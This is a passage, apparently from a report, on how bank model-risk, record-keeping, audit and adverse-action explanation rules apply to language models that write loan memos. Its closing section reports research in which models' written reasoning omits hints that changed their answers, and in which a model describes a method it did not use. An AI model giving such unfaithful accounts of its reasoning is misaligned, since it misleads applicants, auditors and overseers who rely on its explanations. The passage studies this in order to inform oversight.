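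An independent validator who repeats such a test needs to know how close the two results should be. Suppose the model is either always right or always wrong on each of 900 of the 1,000 files, and is right half the time on each of the other 100. The number of correct answers per run then has a standard deviation of 5, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7, or 0.7 percentage points. If the validator's accuracy is 2 points below the developer's, something other than the random draw has probably changed. The usual margin of error for a sample of 1,000 would be too wide here because it allows for differences between samples of files, and both teams used the same files.

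Monitoring includes checking that the system still works as designed. The 2011 guidance said that only approved people should be able to change a model's code and that every change should be logged. A bank that rents its model from a provider can log only the changes to its own prompt and settings.

Monitoring also includes counting overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a high rate of overrides as a sign that a model may need revision. Sampling gives staff a way around this check. If the model recommends approving an applicant on only 38% of runs, a loan officer who wants to approve the loan and runs the file up to three times has a 76% chance of getting a favourable memo. If the officer gets one and the bank keeps only the last memo, its records will show no override. The bank can prevent this by allowing one run per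 file or by logging every run.

Banks that buy models also have to validate their own use of them. Under the 2011 guidance, vendors were expected to supply test results and explain their products' limitations, and banks that couldn't see the code were expected to use more sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Banks can do both through an API. A vendor's published scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle the bank's loan files, because the vendor used different tasks, prompts and settings. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to satisfy themselves that vendor models have been validated to the same standard as internal ones, and to monitor the models against the bank's own outcomes.

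The main practical difficulty is how quickly vendors replace their models. Each replacement is a new model, and the bank should validate it before use. With 60 days' notice, the bank can do this only if it already has its test files, correct answers and pass marks. The 2011 guidance told banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor withdrew a model. A bank that rents a language model should expect to use that plan every year or two.

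### Random methods that banks already validate

Monte Carlo pricing is a good test of the strict argument's premise that only identical outputs are reproducible, because its results are random and banks have validated it for decades. To value a contract this way, a bank simulates many random market paths, calculates what the contract would pay on each, and averages the payments.

Take an option to buy a share for $100 in one year. The share costs $100 today, its volatility is 20% a year and, to keep the example simple, the interest rate is zero. This option has an exact formula, the Black-Scholes formula, which gives a price of $7.97. On simulated paths, the payments have a standard deviation of $13.15. With $N$ independent paths, the standard error of the average, or its typical distance from the exact price, is

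$$\frac{13.15}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

| Number of paths | Standard error of the price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $13.15 |
| 100 | $1.32 |
| 10,000 | $0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.013 |

To make the error ten times smaller, the bank needs 100 times as many paths. With 10,000 paths and new random numbers each time, two runs will typically differ by about 15 cents and will agree to the cent only about 2% of the time. The method would nearly always fail a test that required identical outputs, but the bank knows how large the differences should be and can shrink them by running more paths.

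Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. A one-day 99% VaR, for example, is the loss it should exceed on one day in a hundred. A bank can estimate it by simulating many days and finding the point that separates the worst 1%. If $f$ is the probability density of losses at that point, the standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{N}}.$$

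If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million, the VaR is $2.33 million. The standard error is about $118,000 with 1,000 simulated days and $37,000 with 10,000. These errors are larger than those for an average because few of the simulated days fall near the cutoff.

The Federal Reserve and OCC gave VaR as a well-known example of back-testing. The bank compares its actual profits and losses with the forecast and counts the days on which losses exceeded the VaR. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate 99% VaR should have 2.5 such days on average, and by chance it will have five or more in about 11% of years, so one such day doesn't show that the model is wrong. The agencies also wanted banks to check whether these days cluster and whether other percentiles of the forecast are accurate.

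Under the American guidance, replication doesn't require identical outputs, so the strict argument's premise is wrong. To check a Monte Carlo price, an independent validator can write a separate program, use different random numbers and test whether the two prices differ by more than their standard errors allow. This would fit the 2011 guidance on comparing models, which accepts differences within an appropriate range. A supporter of the strict argument could rightly reply that a bank can get exactly the same price again if it stores the seed and uses the same software and machine. That helps the bank find faults, but the validator doesn't need the seed.

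### How far the comparison holds

Monte Carlo pricing is a weaker precedent for the loan memo because the bank reports the average of thousands of paths but usually files only one memo. No validator would accept an option price taken from a single path, which would be zero 54% of the time and average about $17 the rest of the time.

The bank could get closer by running each file many times and taking the most common recommendation. For the borderline file that the model would approve on 62% of runs and decline on the rest, the majority would favour approval 72% of the time with 5 runs, 89% with 25 and 99% with 101. At the earlier price of 7.4 cents per run, 101 runs would cost about $7.50. If the model approved on only 51% of runs, the bank would need about 13,500 runs, at a cost of $1,000, to reach 99%. The bank would do better to stop at 100 runs, report the split and send close cases to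 an underwriter.

More runs don't make either method correct. A Monte Carlo simulation with the wrong volatility converges on the wrong price, and if a language model usually gives the wrong answer about an applicant, taking the majority of its answers makes the error more consistent. A validator can list the assumptions behind the option price and challenge each one, but nobody can list the assumptions behind the 62%. That figure reflects only how this model responds to this prompt, not the applicant's chance of repaying the loan.

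Rounding errors also matter more for text. If a rounding error changes the payment on one of 10,000 simulated paths by $20, the price moves by a fifth of a cent. In a memo, a rounding error that changes one token can change everything after it. The seed is also less useful, since many vendors no longer accept one. The bank can't average the wording of 101 memos, so even after a vote it has to choose one to put in the file.

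The comparison holds best for validation findings. Accuracy over 1,000 files is an average with a known standard error, and another team can check it with fresh draws, just as it would check an option price. The comparison also works reasonably well for an individual applicant if the bank asks the model for a numerical risk score instead of a memo, since a single memo has no standard error. If a file's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of half a point.

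## What record-keeping and audit rules ask: reconstructing a decision

When a customer complains about a two-year-old loan decision, the bank can reconstruct the decision from its stored records alone, or replay it by running the model again on the stored inputs and comparing the result with the stored output.

Replay needs everything that reconstruction needs, plus a working copy of the old model. If the rerun produces a different memo, that memo can't replace the stored one as evidence, because the officer read the stored one before deciding. Replay is more useful for finding faults, or for testing what the model would have recommended if the applicant had earned more. The main record-keeping rules in the United States and the European Union call for reconstruction, though one American provision lets a firm produce a report again instead of storing it.

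### What American firms must keep

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, is the most detailed of these rules. It applies to brokers and dealers, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bank's loan memos. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep copies of their business communications, including "inter-office memoranda", for at least three years, and ledgers and daily transaction records for at least six. Both kinds of record must be easy to access for the first two years.

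The rule also governs how firms store electronic records. According to an SEC guide, firms once had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Amendments adopted in 2022 kept that option and added a time-stamped audit trail as an alternative. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and it must "permit re-creation of the original record". Re-creation here means recovering the original text from its history of changes, not asking a model to write it again.

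A stored output meets these requirements. A broker that kept only its prompts, planning to regenerate messages on request, would have no copy of what it had sent to customers. It would also struggle to give an examiner any stored record immediately on request, as the rule requires. The broker remains responsible for its records even if it pays another company to store them.

It is less clear which of a model's outputs count as communications. The law firm Covington notes in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) that a chatbot's answers may be communications that a broker has to review and retain. An employee's prompts to a drafting tool are a harder case, because no other person receives them. A cautious broker would keep those too, since storing text is cheap and a missing record is hard to explain.

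A broker must either keep each report on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months or regenerate it promptly on request. If a change to the computer system prevents the broker from reproducing the report in its original format, the broker may run the historical data through the current system and attach an explanation of each change that affected the report. If the system can't reproduce the report in any format, the broker must supply the parameters originally used to generate it.

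This provision is the closest Rule 17a-4 comes to requiring replay, and replay is still optional. It covers version changes but not sampling. A broker whose unchanged model writes a different report on every run would be wiser to store the first report than to rely on the provision, because the second report might flag different accounts.

SEC Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to keep written communications about their recommendations and advice, along with a memorandum of each order, for five years after the end of the fiscal year of the last entry. An adviser that advertises its past performance must also keep the working papers that show how it calculated the figures. If a language model produced a return figure of 7.2%, the adviser would need to store the prices, cash flows and arithmetic along with the figure, so that someone could check the calculation.

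The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, requires firms to keep records for six years when no other rule sets a period (Rule 4511). For language models, it only suggests practices. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, lists practices firms "may want to consider", including storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version they used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this is much more specific than the previous year's report. Logs that followed these suggestions would help firms reconstruct a decision, and FINRA's stated purposes are accountability and troubleshooting.

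FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that the risks of agents "may be compounded by limited auditability" and suggests practices including detailed activity logs. An agent needs a fuller log than a chatbot because its final answer doesn't show which accounts it accessed or which searches it ran.

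The relevant American rule for the loan memo is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any other recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. This almost certainly includes a memo that the officer read before deciding. When the customer complains after exactly two years, the retention period has one month left.

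### What European firms must keep

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to keep records of their services and transactions for five years, or seven if the supervisor asks. Under its detailed rules, a supervisor must be able to piece together each key stage of a transaction from the records and see any corrections, as well as what the records contained before them. So if a model drafts investment advice and an adviser rewrites it, the firm should be able to show both versions.

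High-frequency traders must also keep accurate, chronological records of every order they place or cancel. Any firm that uses trading algorithms must record each material change to the software, including when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what it involved. A firm that let a rented language model choose its trades would find it hard to record every change, because the vendor can alter the serving software without telling anyone. But the firm doesn't have to make the algorithm place the same order again.

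The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for biometric identification but not for credit. A bank therefore has to decide for itself what to record, and the text of the memo is an obvious choice.

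Article 19 covers providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 covers the firms that use it. Both groups must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation they hold under financial services law, which in practice will often mean keeping them for years.

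The phrase about control matters to a bank that rents its model from a vendor. The bank can log everything it sends and receives, but not the reasoning that the vendor withholds or which server handled the request.

The 2026 regulation also exempts systems already in use before December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption may not last long for systems built on rented models. A bank that launches its memo system in early 2027 could qualify, but when the vendor withdraws the underlying model, the bank has to replace the part of the system that writes the memos. A supervisor could reasonably regard that as a significant change.

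| Rule | Who keeps the records | Minimum period | Is a stored output enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, communications | US brokers and dealers | 3 years | Yes |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, unusual-activity reports | US brokers and dealers | 18 months | Yes, and the firm may instead produce the report again |
| SEC Rule 204-2 | US investment advisers | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year | Yes, but advertised performance also needs working papers |
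| FINRA Rule 4511 | US brokers | 6 years if no other period applies | Yes |
| Regulation B | US lenders | 25 months for consumer credit | Yes, with the other information used to evaluate the application |
| MiFID II | EU investment firms | 5 years, or 7 on request | Yes, if the records also show each key stage |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | 6 months | No, the firm also needs logs of events, but no rerun |

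### A log entry for the loan memo

None of these texts sets out a complete log entry for a language model. The table shows what an entry for the loan memo could contain, with a question an examiner might ask about each field.

| Field | Example | Examiner's question |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The bank's instructions, the applicant's file, and the date inserted by the template | What did the bank ask the model to do? |
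| Retrieved documents | Section 4 of the lending policy, in the version of 3 November 2026 | Which policy did the model have in front of it? |
| Model version | The name the bank requested and the name the service returned | Had the bank validated this model? |
| Settings | Reasoning effort "medium", temperature not accepted | Was the system running the way the bank had tested it? |
| Seed | None, because the service doesn't accept one | Could somebody have picked a favourable draw? |
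| Output | The whole memo, ending "Recommendation: approve" | What did the loan officer read? |
| Tool calls | Affordability calculator: $1,178 of debt payments, $3,100 of income, result 38% | Where did the 38% come from? |
| Human edits | Officer changed "steady income" to "seasonal income", then approved the loan | Who made the decision, and what did they change? |
| Time | Request sent at 14:02:07, memo received at 14:02:31, loan approved at 14:12:50 | Did the officer have time to read the memo? |
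| Hash | A fingerprint of this entry and of the one before it | Has anybody altered the record since? |

The log should record the exact prompt that reached the model. Many systems assemble the prompt from a template, a policy manual and the customer's file, so a log of what the employee typed could miss most of it. The log should also include the text of any retrieved documents, or a reference to a stored version that can't change, because a link to the lending policy won't show what the model received once the bank has updated the page.

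Settings are easy to record wrongly. In one of the agent studies described earlier, the logs listed a temperature of zero that the requests had never included. The bank should record what it actually sent and whatever the service reported in its response, and mark any field it can't fill as unknown.

The seed is the only field that is useful almost only for replay. A bank that didn't save it can still show what the officer read and did, but the record is incomplete without the output, which is the main document in the decision.

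A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different string. Because each entry's hash also covers the previous hash, anyone who rewrites an old memo has to recalculate every later hash. An employee who controls the whole log could do that, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside the team, such as its auditor. The hash can show only that the entry hasn't changed since the bank created it, not that the software recorded the right memo in the first place.

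Every run needs its own entry, including those whose memos the officer discarded, so that nobody can hide the repeated runs described earlier.

Storing the text costs very little. The loan file in the earlier cost example has 20,000 tokens of input and 3,400 tokens of reasoning and memo, which come to 94 kilobytes at about four characters per token. A bank with 100,000 files a year would accumulate about 56 gigabytes in six years, which fits on a memory stick. Scanned payslips would take more room.

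### Why the log outlasts the model

A bank can keep a log indefinitely by copying it to new equipment, but it can replay a memo only while someone keeps the model running. The four versions discussed earlier that have published shutdown dates lasted between 14 and 21 months from the dates in their names. Even Regulation B's 25-month retention period is longer than that, so a bank that used any of these versions could not have replayed its memos throughout the period.

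Suppose a model version is available for 16 months and a bank uses it to write memos at a steady rate throughout. The bank can replay a memo written on the first day for the full 16 months, but the average memo for only eight.

| Retention period | Share of the period in which the average memo can be replayed |
|---|---|
| 25 months (Regulation B) | 32% |
| 3 years (broker communications) | 22% |
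| 5 years (MiFID II) | 13% |
| 6 years (FINRA Rule 4511) | 11% |

If a retention rule required firms to replay their memos, they could hardly use rented models. Even with the AI Act's six-month minimum, a memo written in the last six months before a model version is withdrawn could not be replayed for the full retention period.

The bank should therefore do any replay it wants while the model version is still available. It could rerun a random sample of each month's files within a few weeks, store the results beside the original memos, and run a larger sample when the vendor gives notice of a shutdown. Two years later it could no longer rerun the complainant's file, but it would have good evidence of how often recommendations changed when it reran similar files.

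### Privacy and deletion

Privacy law, by contrast, limits what a bank can keep. The full prompt contains payslips, bank statements and a credit report, so logging it creates a second copy of some of the most sensitive information the bank holds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to keep only the personal data it needs for a given purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased.

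That right has exceptions for data that a firm must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so a customer generally can't force a bank to erase a memo during a mandatory retention period. The exceptions last only as long as the legal duty or need does. They also make it harder to justify keeping everything in case a replay is useful, because no retention rule in the table requires one. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act set a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but both allow other law, particularly data-protection law, to override it.

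A bank that keeps a memo in storage nobody can erase might still be unable to remove it once the required period ends. The SEC's audit-trail option doesn't permit real deletion during that period either, because the firm must still be able to restore the original.

One solution is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The encrypted text stays in place and the chain of hashes still works, but nobody can read the entries. The bank should calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. Otherwise, someone who knew the rest of a short record could try "approve" and "decline" and see which one matched the hash.

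Another option is to store each document once and put a reference and a hash in the log instead of a copy. The payslips then stay in the customer's file under their own retention period, but the bank has to make sure its document system doesn't delete them while the log still depends on them.

Deleting the payslips from the prompt also prevents replay, because the bank can no longer give the model the same input, even if it has kept the seed, the weights and the old graphics card.

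### Checking a replay within a tolerance

The bank may have the model and want to confirm that a stored memo came from it. Comparing the memo character by character with a newly generated one won't work well, because one rounding difference can change a token and everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates such differences.

The Token-DiFR method checks the stored memo without regenerating it. It gives the model the original prompt and the memo, then calculates which token the model would have produced at each position, given the stored text before it. A mismatch at the tenth token therefore can't affect the check of the eleventh. The check is also fast because the model can process all the positions at once instead of generating one token at a time.

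The method relies on how most serving software randomly picks a token. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, instead of laying the probabilities along a line as in the earlier example. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token has the same chance of being picked as it does with the line. The seed determines the random numbers, so a checker who knows the seed can recalculate them exactly. Any difference between the checker's totals and the original totals must then come from the scores.

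Call the token that the checker would choose $c$ and the stored token $m$. With scores $s$, random numbers $g$ and temperature $T$, the gap between them is

$$(s_c + T g_c) - (s_m + T g_m).$$

If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. In the loan example, the scores were 2 for approve, 1 for decline and 0 for refer. With a temperature of 1 and random numbers of −0.30, 0.69 and 0.40 from the seed, the totals are 1.70, 1.69 and 0.40, so the checker would choose "approve". If the stored memo has "decline", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "refer", the gap is 1.30, and the bank should look for another cause, such as a different model version or an altered record.

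Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. When the stored text came from a correct setup, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, which means fewer than six mismatches on average in a 300-token memo. They also introduced deliberate faults, such as compressing a model to 4-bit numbers, which the method detected almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output.

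Subtler faults took more text to detect. Detecting lower precision in the model's cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which is 4 to 17 memos, or one or two files if the bank has also stored the reasoning. The basic method couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the largest model with records from different types of graphics card. It did better when the checker used the same type of card and the same software as the original.

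Someone also has to decide how large a difference between outputs is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues set the limit by measuring the differences between setups they trusted. On the largest model, one supposedly correct piece of software produced differences as large as those from the reduced-precision cache, and they left it out of their main comparison. They note that users must decide whether to treat such differences as harmless. A bank should set its limit before it checks a disputed memo, since it could otherwise choose one that gives the answer it wants.

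The tolerance also weakens the check in the cases that matter most, where "approve" and "decline" are nearly tied, because a memo with either word would pass. The check can confirm that the stored memo is a plausible output of the stated model, but an auditor needs the log to establish which recommendation the officer received.

A checker needs the model's weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. A bank that runs its own model can record all of these, and the method works with unmodified vLLM. If the bank rents a closed model, it doesn't have the weights, so only the vendor could run the check. For an open-weight model hosted elsewhere, the bank can send test requests at temperature zero, which requires no seed, and compare the answers with those from its own copy.

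Other methods work when the seed is missing. The simplest measures how improbable each stored token was under the model. It needs about five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, and a dishonest provider can evade it by adjusting the temperature. In Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, the server saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as the model generates text. This method can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. In the hardest case they tested, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, or about 25 kilobytes for 3,400 tokens of reasoning and memo.

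But this kind of fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text. Someone could write a memo by hand, run it through the correct model and save a valid fingerprint. The seed-based check is much harder to cheat because the seed leaves few acceptable tokens at each position.

Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest assurance, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving a 300-token memo would take about nine days. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, is more practical. It checks each token before the user sees it, so a bank that still has the same setup should be able to reproduce the logged text exactly.

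### Why auditors test some controls only once

Auditors face a similar problem in reperformance, where they independently carry out a procedure or control that the company performed and compare the results. For example, an auditor might compare the income on a loan application with the payslips and see whether the bank's own check reached the same conclusion.

For a manual control that staff perform many times a day, auditors commonly test 25 or more instances, because people get tired and make mistakes. For an automated control, they often test only one instance of each kind of case. International Standard on Auditing 330 has long explained that a program can be expected to work consistently unless someone changes it. American standards go further and say auditors may rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control if they can verify that the control hasn't changed and that the company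 properly controls changes to its programs.

Suppose a program flags any application whose stated income differs from a typed payslip figure by more than 5%. Testing it on one file with a 4% difference and one with a 6% difference can show that it applies the rule correctly. Now suppose a language model reads scanned payslips and decides whether they support the stated income. If it gets 5% of files wrong, a test of a single file will miss the problem 95% of the time, and a test of 25 files will miss it 28% of the time.

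Even if the bank makes the model repeatable, an auditor can't rely on testing a single instance, because that also requires the program to apply the same simple rule to every file. A model with greedy decoding and a batch-invariant server could read one applicant's payslip correctly every time and misread the next applicant's every time. The auditor would learn nothing about the second payslip from testing the first, and would still need to test a sample of files.

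The main American guidance on such controls comes from COSO, a private committee whose 2013 framework most listed US companies use to assess their internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's five components and 17 principles to generative models. It sorts uses of the models into eight types and gives minimum expectations for controls and some initial metrics. The types listed in Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* include automated reconciliation and continuous monitoring, both of which auditors may want to rely on.

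COSO intends the guidance partly for external auditors. According to the accounting firm EisnerAmper, COSO's position is that outputs are probabilistic and that companies should treat them as assertions to validate, not as reliable facts. An auditor would normally want evidence for an assertion, and one correct example is weak evidence that a process is reliable when it can go wrong at random.

Auditors use standard sampling statistics to set the sample size. The auditor first chooses a tolerable failure rate, the highest rate at which the control would still be good enough. The table shows how many independently chosen files the auditor must test to conclude that the true failure rate is below that limit.

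| Tolerable failure rate | No failures found, 90% confidence | No failures found, 95% confidence | One failure found, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 473 |

For a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor therefore needs 59 files instead of one. That is about as many as auditors already test for important manual controls. The auditor should select the files at random from the whole year.

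If the bank used three versions during the year, a sample of 59 files could include very few from a version that ran for only a month. An auditor who wanted the same assurance about each version would need 59 files from each, or 177 in total. The vendor's faults cause a similar problem, because errors from a single week are not independent of one another and a random sample could easily miss them.

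The log contains the payslips and the model's conclusion, so the auditor can check whether the conclusion was right by reading the payslips, without running the model. This is also a more independent test than a rerun, which could repeat the model's mistake. Reperforming the control this way depends on the quality of the records and works just as well after the vendor has withdrawn the model.

Companies can also reduce the sample by placing a conventional control after the model. If the model extracts figures from 500 invoices and a simple program checks that they add up to the total in the ledger, the auditor can test the program once and rely on it to catch any error that changes the total. It wouldn't catch two errors that cancel out, or an amount posted to the wrong account. Where there is no such check, the control is usually a person who reviews the model's work, and the auditor has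 to test whether that person really reviews it. In the loan example, the officer approved the loan ten minutes and 19 seconds after receiving the memo. If the log showed many approvals within three seconds, that would suggest that nobody was reading the memos.

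## What explanation duties ask: stating the actual reasons

Customers in both the United States and the European Union have a legal right to some explanation of why a bank refused them a loan. A log that establishes which memo the loan officer read doesn't establish the reason for the refusal. When a bank uses a language model, the duty to explain is harder to meet than the record-keeping rules, because the model can write a convincing reason that had no influence on the result.

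### Specific reasons under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, require American lenders to explain refusals. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice must either state specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

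Congress wanted applicants to learn something from a refusal. The 1976 legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives examples of reasons for denial, such as a short residence in the area, a recent job change and overextended finances.

The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, although more than four are unlikely to help. But the lender must disclose the real reason even when its connection to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

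Where the reasons must come from depends on how the lender decides.

| How the lender decides | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring system | The factors actually scored, with no principal reason left out |
| Judgmental system | The factors in the applicant's record that the person deciding actually reviewed |
| Scoring combined with judgment | The stage the applicant failed, or both stages if the score fell in a grey band and a person then refused |
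| Automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered it |

The loan memo fits the second row best, because Regulation B treats any system as judgmental unless it is a statistically sound credit scoring system. If the officer reads the file and the memo, then denies the loan because of the applicant's debts, the bank has a true reason to give, even if the memo emphasized something else. The officer should write that reason down at the time. If the officer follows every memo without opening the file, no person has reviewed the factors, and the bank can offer only the account the model generated.

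### The two circulars on AI refusals

The CFPB once took the position, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, printed in the Federal Register in April 2024 (CFPB, 2024), the bureau added that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons weren't accurate.

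Neither circular still stands. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

The withdrawn circulars interpreted a regulation that remains in force, so their withdrawal changed less than it might seem to. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, a lender still can't satisfy the rule by ticking the closest reason on the form if that wasn't the factor it used. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), also explains how lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court. The withdrawal removed an explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but the regulation never contained an exception for complex models.

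Some states require more. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A bank that has logged the full prompt will find it fairly easy to show the data.

### The European right to an explanation

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71 of the law's preamble. Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained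 a right to an explanation.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled that argument. The 2023 judgment (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone. The same reasoning could apply to a bank whose officer nearly always follows the memo. The bank might reply that the memo is an internal working paper, whereas SCHUFA was a separate company selling scores.

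The other judgment is the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable her "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

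SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the more demanding part of the ruling, which requires a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the calculation satisfies this. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

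Before this ruling, some courts had accepted much less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes a case in which an Amsterdam appeal court required only the aggregate weights, or how much each factor counts across all customers. A bank could list those weights for a scorecard, but it couldn't read them from a language model's parameters, because none of the billions of parameters is the weight of a factor such as income.

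Two newer laws cover decisions in which a person takes part. One is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose Article 18(8) has applied since 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision, and can have a person review the outcome. The loan memo therefore falls under the directive even if the officer reviews every file carefully.

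Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, so Górski concludes that the credit directive displaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 should matter more for life and health insurance, because the AI Act treats risk assessment and pricing there as high-risk uses and the credit directive doesn't apply.

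The American commentary and the European judgment both use the word "actually". Both require an account of what happened in the particular case, so a plausible account of what could have happened is not enough.

### Why a model's explanation may not describe its decision

Suppose the model declines the example file, which it does on 24% of runs at temperature 1, and the officer asks it why. Three things have happened by the time the officer reads the answer.

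1. The model computed probabilities for the recommendation, and a random number between 0.665 and 0.910 turned them into "decline".
2. The software gave the model the file, the memo and the new question, and the model wrote an explanation, again one randomly drawn token at a time.
3. The bank treated the second text as a description of the first event.

The software doesn't guarantee that third step. When the model writes its explanation, it can use its internal calculations about the earlier text, but its training doesn't ensure that it reports them correctly. It has no access to the random number, only to the text of the memo, which ends in "decline". A sensible continuation of such a text is a list of the applicant's weaknesses. If the draw had been 0.40, the same question would have produced a list of strengths.

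Asking the model for reasons before its recommendation helps somewhat, because the reasons then influence the recommendation. But the model may already be likely to recommend refusal because of a factor missing from its stated reasons, and generate reasons that support refusal.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), warns that reasoning which resembles human thinking may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. It cites Anthropic research that partly traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model correctly added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

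Another experiment by Anthropic researchers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that changed their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. A loan file can easily contain a similar hint, for example a note from a branch manager who dislikes the application.

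In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both, with a coherent argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, on 0.04%.

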